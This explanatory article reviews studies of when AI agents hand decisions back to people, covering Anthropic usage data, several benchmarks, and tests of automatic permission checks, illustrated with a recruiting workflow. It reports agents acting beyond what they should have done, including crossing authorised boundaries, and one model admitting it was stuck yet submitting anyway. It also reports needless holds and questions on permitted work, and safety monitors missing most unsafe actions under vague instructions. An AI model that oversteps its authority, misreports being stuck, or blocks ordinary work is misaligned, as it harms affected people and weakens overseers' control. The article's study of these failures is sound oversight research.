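Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%) and to get credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. When users interrupted Claude, their most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, so Claude had often not asked for something it needed.

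Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

The 0.8% figure is a poor measure of a workflow's stakes because it counts actions, not the people they affect. Suppose a recruiting agent reads and scores 400 applications in 800 actions, then sends 388 rejections and 12 invitations one at a time. The rejections make up 32% of its actions. If it sends them all in one batch, they make up about 0.1%, even though the same 388 people are rejected.

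Claude classified all these data, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying conversations. In the company's checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with human involvement are probably lower. Some of the riskiest actions may have been simulations, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models. Above all, nobody marked which decisions Claude should have handed back, so the study cannot measure how many it missed.

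### When someone points to the decision

A benchmark can supply correct answers, which real use lacks. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) gives models 106 workplace decisions, each stopped just before an agent acts. The model sees the request, the proposed action and the evidence, then decides whether to proceed or hold the action for review. Holding is the correct answer in five cases that resemble the recruiting workflow: an automatic rejection modeled on the *Workday* dispute, a screen that uses applicants' birth dates, a question about the scope of a permission, a vendor payment and Air Canada's bereavement-fare promise.

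Across 30 model configurations, models allowed 1.0% of the actions they should have held and held 28.1% of those they should have allowed. They seldom approved a dangerous action when asked about it directly. But being asked alerted them to the decision, so the test could not detect models that would otherwise have missed it.

Many of the dangerous cases also come from well-known incidents. Models judged these correctly 98.5% of the time, but only 63.8% of the time on similar cases where the evidence had already resolved the risk. Models may recognise a famous scandal more easily than they weigh evidence. The labels may also explain part of the gap, which shrank to about four points when Serdar and Mertayak used the majority view of three other raters instead.

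The measured rate of needless holds depends partly on how the benchmark labels its cases. In one case, an agent proposes to advance a job candidate, the evidence refers to signed audits, and the benchmark counts holding the action as a mistake. But Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified person to review such a recommendation. Serdar and Mertayak accept that this case and a similar credit decision may leave ordinary business conditions unstated. Without the two cases, the rate of needless holds falls to 25.5%.

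Needless questions would be a bigger problem at work than in the benchmark, where almost half the cases are dangerous. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 access requests that look risky, but only ten are dangerous. At the benchmark's rates, it would hand back nearly all of the ten, along with about 278 harmless requests. The administrator would answer about 28 needless questions for each useful one. Reviewers who see many requests also tend to catch fewer bad ones.

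### Ordinary requests

Models are worse at stopping when the danger is less dramatic. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. In each scenario, the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer-science students independently labelled the scenarios, and the table compares some of the models with their majority label.

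| Model | Acted when the students would have stopped | Stopped when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |

These models made needless stops at fairly similar rates but differed much more in how often they acted when they should have stopped. The students are a small group who often disagreed, so the percentages are rough. A payroll manager might well want an agent to stop more often than the students did.

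Pochampally also changed one feature of a scenario at a time to see what made models more cautious. When the user had not asked for the action, every model became less likely to take it, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making the action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models.

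Models therefore responded more reliably to whether the user had requested an action than to the action's effects. This protects a user whose agent might exceed its instructions, but does much less to protect an applicant whom the user has told the agent to reject.

However, the finding about stakes is uncertain. In 13 of the 24 scenario pairs that tested stakes or reversibility, something else changed too. When Pochampally used only the remaining pairs, Claude Opus 4.8's response to higher stakes rose to 100 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 42 to 12.

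### Gaps that appear halfway through

The need for help often becomes clear only after an agent has started a task. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), annotators removed or obscured essential information in 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing definition of "quick" in a request to count "quick" pit stops. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, and had to resolve every gap to complete a task correctly.

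With full information, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved only 5% to 39%. On the programming tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to less than 10%. The models found 14% to 61% of the gaps, depending on the model and type of task, and 44% to 74% of their questions were needless. The share of needless questions may be overstated, because the simulated person dismissed even sensible questions if they did not match a gap on the annotators' list.

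OpenAI's models rarely detected that anything was missing. On database tasks, 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures came from applying a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected the problem but did not act on it. In 45% of the failures the researchers classed as alignment problems, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

An agent that has to ask all its questions at the start will miss gaps that only become visible during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the description of each database task, without access to the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. A recruiting agent might similarly need to read the applications before it discovers that "relevant experience" could include work at a volunteer field hospital.

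Training can improve this behaviour. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for useful questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, and it then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training a model only on database work also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa. The researchers did not test whether the skill extends to decisions about people.

### From judging an action to taking it

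A model can advise caution about a proposed action and still take a similar one when it has the tools. Pochampally gave the ten models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, without showing them the proposed action. The models could always ask the user, but every model asked less often than it had when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had acted least often against the students' advice, asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks.

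The models may have missed the decision because nobody pointed it out, or noticed it and carried on to finish the task. Pochampally changed several things at once and can't say which caused the drop. Either way, an employer that tests an agent by asking "would you check with someone first?" will probably overestimate how often it checks.

According to Tenten, a vendor's developer blog, OpenAI found unintended behaviour in 22.0% of its computer-use tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% of its tests of the newer GPT-6 Astra. With Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic check, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. The check cut Sol's rate by about four-fifths but Astra's by only a quarter, perhaps because the mistakes a more careful agent still makes are also hard for a similar model to spot.

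A model can avoid unintended behaviour by asking for confirmation, by refusing or by choosing a safer method, so these figures do not show how often it asks. A single figure for computer use also cannot show how often the model would hand back a job rejection or an access grant.

Astra did even better in a test that gave the models an opportunity to cross a boundary, never doing so, while Sol did in 48.2% of cases. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that relies on an agent's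 discretion should therefore retest the agent whenever its model changes.

### The test of 128 ambiguous cases

If the agent fails to stop, a second model might stop it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code, does well against plainly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 harder requests, written so that the user's general aim was clear but the limits were not. The user might leave open which items the agent should change, how much it could affect or how risky the action was.

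BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the agent took or attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 safe actions and missed 115 of the unsafe ones, or 81%. It missed so many partly because it does not send some kinds of action to its classifier, and these made up more than a third of all the actions. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unsafe actions it did examine.

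The four main tests of such checks used very different cases.

| Test | Unsafe cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent going too far | 9.7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026, auto mode | 1,053 plainly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic, March 2026, auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent going too far | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, auto mode | 142 actions under deliberately vague instructions | 81% |

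Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the workload and do not think the two results contradict each other. Their figure does not mean auto mode misses 81% of dangerous actions in ordinary use. They used a Claude model, with some human checks, to judge which actions were unsafe, and another judge might reasonably disagree where a user has not set clear limits. Anthropic may also have improved auto mode's check since April.

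The result is still a warning for offices, where people often give vague instructions. A recruiter who tells an agent to "close the logistics vacancy" might want it to remove the advertisement or to reject everyone who has not had an interview. Auto mode also missed 94% of the actions that affected single items, compared with 78% of those that affected larger groups. Wrongly rejecting one applicant would be a single-item action, which a check could easily overlook.

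### Fixed triggers against the model's discretion

A company can avoid relying on the agent's judgment by setting fixed triggers, such as a list of actions or a spending limit. Software can enforce these even when the agent would not stop on its own.

Pochampally used a simple keyword rule to show the appeal and weakness of fixed triggers. The rule asked for permission if certain risk words appeared and requested information if the text contained certain phrases about missing facts. It agreed with the students on 69% of the scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. That comparison is biased in the rule's favour because Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios, to show that a high score can mislead. When one important feature changed, the rule changed its answer in only nine of 48 pairs (19%), whereas the models' behaviour shifted as intended in 46% to 71% of them.

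Fixed triggers and discretion therefore tend to miss different things in the recruiting workflow.

| Step | Why a fixed trigger might miss it | Why the agent might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the top twelve | The list includes "reject" but not "invite" | It looks like scheduling |
| Reject the field-hospital applicant | A score limit treats her like everyone else below it | It trusts the low score |
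| Assign a powerful payroll role | Nobody has added the new role to the list | The role is the quickest way to finish by Monday |
| Move an interview to next week | Rescheduling is on the routine list | It does not check when the panel will decide |
| Write "we can sort something out on salary" | The sentence contains no figure | It looks like politeness |

A trigger on every rejection would catch the field-hospital applicant's case, but it would also send the manager 387 others without marking which one was unusual. An agent that read the whole application might flag it. But a trigger on every payroll role would work even if a deadline skewed the agent's judgment. So the company could let the agent hand back more decisions than the list requires, but never fewer. The manager would lose some time if the agent were overcautious, but every decision on the list would still reach a person even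 if it were overconfident.

Written rules that the agent applies itself are a compromise. When an explicit policy determined the right answer, the three models Pochampally tested were at least 97% accurate, and all six of their errors were needless questions. But those exercises were short, and in the earlier tests of agents that choose between more and less powerful tools, instructions helped less after a tool had failed. The company should therefore have software enforce the most important rules.

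Letting an agent decide whether to ask a person makes more sense when it lacks a fact than when it lacks permission. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing fact or ask a busy person. Once the agent has finished its other work, its best policy depends on how many searches have failed. It can also keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. A recruiting agent could reasonably use this approach to find the current pay scale, but finding it would not authorise the agent to send the offer.

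The agent should also ask for facts and permission separately. When Pochampally replied "yes" to a model's simple permission question, the model took the action 97.5% of the time. When the question also offered an alternative, the model took the action 65% of the time. If a manager just replies "yes" to "Shall I send the offer now, or wait for the reference?", it isn't clear which option the manager means.

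*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may learn whether it needs help by waiting, but that help is most useful before an irreversible step. In recruiting, that step can come early. If an agent doesn't consult the manager until the final offer, it has already excluded most of the applicants.

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time as evidence accumulates, while always requiring approval for a minimum set of actions. Evidence from one class does not count towards another, so a year of faultless interview emails would not justify letting the agent choose payroll roles.

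The agent's questions can help the company improve its triggers. When an agent stops under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), it records a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. If the agent keeps stopping over the same payroll role, the company may need a clearer policy.

These records contain only the decisions the agent recognised. To find the others, someone has to read a sample of the steps it took without asking. If 1% of those steps were material judgments it missed, a random sample of 100 would have about a 63% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance.
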